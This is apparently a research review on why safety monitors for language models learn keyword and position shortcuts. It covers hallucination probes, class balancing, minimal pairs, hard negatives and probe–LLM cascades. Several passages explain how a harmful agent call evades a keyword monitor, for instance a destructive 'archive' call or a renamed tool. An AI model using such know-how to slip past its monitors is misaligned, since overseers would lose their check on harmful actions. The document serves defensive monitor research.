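For runs of up to nine tokens, the top-8 average equals the highest single-window value, because at least eight windows contain the whole run. The two differ only for runs of 10 to 22 tokens, and only slightly. Unless the code spaces the windows apart in a way the formula doesn't show, the loss can't be working by requiring evidence from different parts of the text.

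The variance penalty doesn't add the missing requirement either. If a keyword raises the logits of 16 windows in a harmless 2,000-token text from −2 to 2, the penalty is 0.003, while the cross-entropy on that text is 2.13. The penalty grows with the square of the logits' spread, so it would matter more for a probe with larger logits.

A more likely reason for the improvement is that the top-8 loss ignores all text outside the top eight windows, which cover only 23 tokens when they are neighbours. Softmax weighting at a temperature of 1 still raises the scores of many low-scoring windows in a harmful exchange, as the earlier calculation for the digoxin answer showed. If this is right, a lower softmax temperature might give much of the same benefit, but the ablation doesn't include one.

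When a failure really is one token long, the 16-token averaging already requires a logit above 30, and the top-8 loss does no further damage. At inference, He and colleagues smooth the window scores again with a moving average, which lowers the wrong dose's highest score in the table from 0.5 to about −0.05.

A loss that did require separate evidence would be far worse at detecting short harms. With eight separate windows, the single token would need a logit above 254, and even the 20-token destructive call in the table stays below zero. Weapons instructions go on for many sentences, so waiting for more evidence has little downside. The digoxin answer contains one wrong dose and nothing else that could support the alarm. A monitor for such errors has to be able to raise an alarm from a single short run of tokens, which makes it more dependent on hard negatives.

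### When position gives the answer away

A token's position in the text can also be a shortcut. In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) studied models that describe images and sometimes name objects that aren't there. Earlier work had reported that a model pays more attention to the image when it names a real object. They found that this pattern mostly reverses among words at the same position in the description.

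The reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, where a trend within groups disappears or changes direction in the combined data. Attention to the image falls as a description goes on, and hallucinated objects tend to come late. Suppose early objects get an attention of 0.30 when real and 0.32 when hallucinated, while late ones get 0.10 and 0.12. If 80% of real objects come early but only 20% of hallucinated ones do, the averages are 0.26 for real objects and 0.16 for hallucinated ones. A probe that learned to treat low attention as a sign of hallucination would mostly be flagging words because they came late.

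Repetition has a similar effect, because real objects often recur, hallucinated ones usually appear once, and a first mention gets more attention than a later one. Zohrabi and colleagues found that the attention gap between real and hallucinated objects largely disappears when they compare only first mentions.

They deal with this in two steps. They first balance the classes within each group of tokens that share a position and repetition count, so that half of each group is hallucinated and neither feature predicts the label. The detector trained on these data gives a probability $f$. A separate small model learns the true rate $g$ for each group from the unbalanced data, and the final probability is

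$$p=\frac{f\,g}{f\,g+(1-f)(1-g)} .$$

This is the prior correction from the previous section, applied separately to each group.

The same method could handle calls named "delete". Suppose 90 of 100 harmful calls have that name, along with 100 of 9,900 harmless ones. An ordinary class weight of 99 on the harmful calls balances the two classes but leaves the name as informative as before.

| | Calls named "delete" | Other calls |
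|---|---|---|
| True share harmful | 47% | 0.1% |
| Harmful share of the weight, class weight of 99 | 98.9% | 9.2% |
| Harmful share, balanced within each group | 50% | 50% |
| Final probability when $f$ is 90% | 89% | 0.9% |

Balancing within groups removes the training benefit of learning the name. But each of the ten harmful calls with another name now counts 980 times, so one wrong label among them would greatly distort what the monitor learns.

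Restoring the true rates also makes the decision depend on the name again, as the last row shows. This is correct if future calls resemble the training data, but risky if someone wants to avoid the monitor, because a destructive call under another name gets a final probability below 1%. A developer who expects attackers should probably use $f$ alone for the alarm and keep the restored probability for estimating how much harm occurs.

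With the model LLaVA 1.5, Zohrabi and colleagues report an accuracy of 90.0% and an AUROC of 93.5, up from 84.5% and 90.2 for the best earlier method. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a detector that called every object real would score about 84%. They calculate precision and recall with real objects as the positive class. Together with the accuracy, these figures imply that the detector catches about 60% of hallucinated objects and that about three in four of its flags are correct.

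The ablation measured how many descriptions still contained a hallucinated object after the detector's scores had guided a correction. The rate was 19.4% on average with the full method, 25.8% with one detector trained on the unbalanced data with all the same features, and 36.1% when position and repetition were left out. Removing these two features was therefore worse than letting the detector use them as shortcuts. Balancing helped mostly when another language model deleted the flagged objects. It made almost no difference (25.2% against 25.5%) when the scores were used only to choose between candidate descriptions.

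### Pairs that differ only in the decisive tokens

Balancing works only for shortcuts the developer has thought of. A minimal pair is two texts that differ only in the decisive tokens, which automatically balances everything else. The digoxin answer with 1.25 milligrams and the same answer with 0.125 milligrams have the same topic, style and length, and the dose appears in the same place.

The effect on a linear probe is easy to see. Write the activations at the wrong dose as $c+d$ and at the correct dose as $c-d$, where $c$ is what the two have in common. If the probe gives both the same probability $p$, a training step changes $w$ in proportion to

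$$(1-p)(c+d)-p\,(c-d)=(1-2p)\,c+d .$$

The shared part $c$ contains the drug's name and the fact that the token is a digit. Training pushes its contribution towards $p=0.5$, where it drops out of the formula and leaves only the difference between right and wrong.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the report on the first version of the guard mentioned earlier, applies a looser form of this idea at scale. It divides harmful requests into fine subcategories and generates a harmless twin for each, with the same topic and vocabulary but a legitimate purpose, such as journalism or defence. The smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters, reached an average F1 of 90.9 and a false positive rate of 4.3% on seven benchmarks. These results reflect the whole training recipe, so they don't measure the twins' contribution.

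Such twins work for requests that are harmful because of their purpose. A wrong dose needs a more closely matched pair, and the pairs can introduce their own shortcuts. If every wrong dose is ten times too high, the monitor may learn to flag doses without a leading zero. The same figure should therefore be wrong in some texts and right in others. For example, 1.25 milligrams is a normal starting dose of bisoprolol, another heart drug. An invented precedent would be paired with a real but obscure case, because a famous one would teach the monitor to flag obscurity. The agent's two sessions would contain the same delete call and differ only in the earlier connection setting.

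### Hard negatives that teach the wrong lesson

Adding hard negatives of the wrong kind can make a monitor much worse. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 harmful requests in several ways. Some versions of the monitor were trained on three wordings of each request, from indirect to blunt, with the same intent. The general hard negatives came from OR-Bench, a public set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. Karne set every threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chats. All figures in the table are percentages.

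| Training data | Indirect harmful requests caught | Indirect harmless requests flagged | XSTest prompts flagged | Harmful requests caught on 24 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 23.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 44.2 |
| Harmful requests as written, ordinary chats | 42.2 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 46.1 |
| The same, plus general hard negatives | 3.5 | 0.0 | 9.6 | 33.4 |
| Harmful requests in three wordings, ordinary chats | 97.8 | 16.1 | 11.2 | 64.0 |
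| Three wordings of harmful and harmless requests | 88.9 | 1.1 | 9.4 | 55.3 |
| The same, plus matched hard negatives and a penalty | 87.6 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 52.4 |

Training on the general hard negatives nearly eliminated the guard's ability to catch indirect requests. Karne explains that these prompts are mostly indirect in tone and all labeled safe, so the guard learned to treat indirect wording as safe. When only harmful requests were worded indirectly, the guard learned the opposite and flagged 16% of harmless requests. Including every wording under both labels removed most of that error but modestly lowered recall.

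Fine-tuning on harmful text also made the guard more sensitive to alarming words. False alarms on XSTest rose from 0.4% to 13.7%, because none of the harmless training examples contained such words. For the last row, Karne added harmless requests that do contain them, in all three wordings, and a penalty for scoring harmless text differently from the original guard. This halved the remaining false alarms. Karne made both changes at once, so their separate effects are unknown.

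The experiment used whole prompts and one main guard, although the results also held for Llama Guard 3. Like the digoxin calculation, it indicates that the number of hard negatives matters less than whether each surface feature occurs with both labels. For example, a thousand correct doses in textbook prose won't help much if all the wrong doses occur in chatty answers.

### Tests for shortcuts

An ordinary test set often has the same shortcut as the training data. If five of 1,000 harmless test answers mention digoxin and all 100 harmful ones do, a monitor that reacts only to the drug's name has an AUROC of 0.998. On minimal pairs, it does no better than chance because it gives both versions the same score. Developers should therefore report how often the monitor scores the harmful version of a pair higher than the harmless one, as well as the usual measures.

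Texts in which the keyword and the harm come apart are the most informative, as the agent example shows.

| Agent's call | Harmful | Score from a keyword monitor |
|---|---|---|
| "delete" on live customer records | yes | high |
| "delete" on a test copy | no | high |
| "archive", which erases the live records | yes | low |
| "read" on live customer records | no | low |

Only harmless texts that contain the usual keywords and harmful texts that lack them can show that a monitor has learned the keywords instead of the harm. Test sets such as XSTest cover the first kind but not the second. A monitor can pass them by flagging less text overall, so the developer also needs harmful texts without the keywords.

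If no ready-made pairs exist, a developer can take texts that triggered an alarm, replace the decisive tokens with harmless ones, and see whether the score falls. As a control, the developer can change an irrelevant number of similar length, which should leave the score about the same. The control is needed because a clumsy edit can change the score by making the text strange. Even "make a bread" is slightly odd.

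The reverse test changes the suspected shortcut, for instance by renaming the tool, and leaves the harm in place. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* points out that a changed verdict is evidence of a shortcut only if the edit preserves all safety-relevant information. Renaming a tool can fail this condition, because the name is sometimes relevant to safety.

Li and Liu look for unsuspected keywords by feeding every token in the vocabulary to the trained monitor by itself, which takes little compute. No single token is an attack, so any token the monitor flags reveals a bias. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing the biased tokens, added them to the training data, and retrained the monitor from scratch. Accuracy on their 339 texts with trigger words rose from 64.3% to 87.3%, and accuracy on real attacks rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%. Fine-tuning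 the existing monitor on the new texts reached only 68.1%, so a shortcut seems hard to remove once learned.

The improvement is probably smaller on real traffic, because GPT-4o-mini also wrote the test texts from the same kind of prompt. *CAPTURE* (2025) is closer to real use because it places the trigger words in requests that suit a particular application, such as one about films or shares. The token-by-token audit would find a monitor that fires on "delete" or "digoxin", but not one that fires on correct and incorrect doses alike, since a dose is only wrong in context.

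### A second check that reads the context

An operator can also accept that the monitor is partly a keyword detector and pass its alarms to a text monitor. Kramár and colleagues built a cascade of this kind for Gemini. A probe scores every prompt, and a prompted language model decides the prompts with mid-range scores. The cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower weighted error than either monitor alone, though the error bars were wide.

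The second monitor isn't necessarily better at telling a keyword from an attack. Kramár and colleagues tested hard negatives that security experts had selected and labelled, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. Their selected probe flagged 6.7% of the hard negatives and 0.7% of everyday prompts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.1% of the hard negatives and 0.3% of everyday prompts. The published rates on hard negatives, except those for the probe trained on long prompts, are all multiples of 1/149, so the selected probe probably raised 10 false alarms and Gemini 21. The probe had trained on hard negatives, while Gemini had only a prompt.

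Wang and colleagues' probes were misled by the models' activations, but the same models classified at least 96.5% of the same prompts correctly when asked directly. This is encouraging, but counting words also worked well on those datasets, so the result is weak evidence about difficult cases. The keyword-dense prompts and minimal pairs described above would be a better test.

In Kramár and colleagues' cascade, a prompt with a very high probe score triggers an alarm without a check by the second monitor. A monitor that has learned a keyword will often give very high scores to prompts that contain it, so an operator who suspects a shortcut should send the highest-scoring prompts to the second monitor too.

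A second monitor that checks only the first monitor's alarms can't catch the harmful calls that the first one passes. The "archive" call that erases live records gets a low score, so it never reaches the language model that does the second check. Running both monitors on every call would help only if they missed different things, and they often miss the same ones. Karne found that 15 of 21 pairs of monitors missed the same requests more often than independent errors would predict. To find the first monitor's misses, an operator would have to also send the second monitor a random sample of the low-scoring calls.
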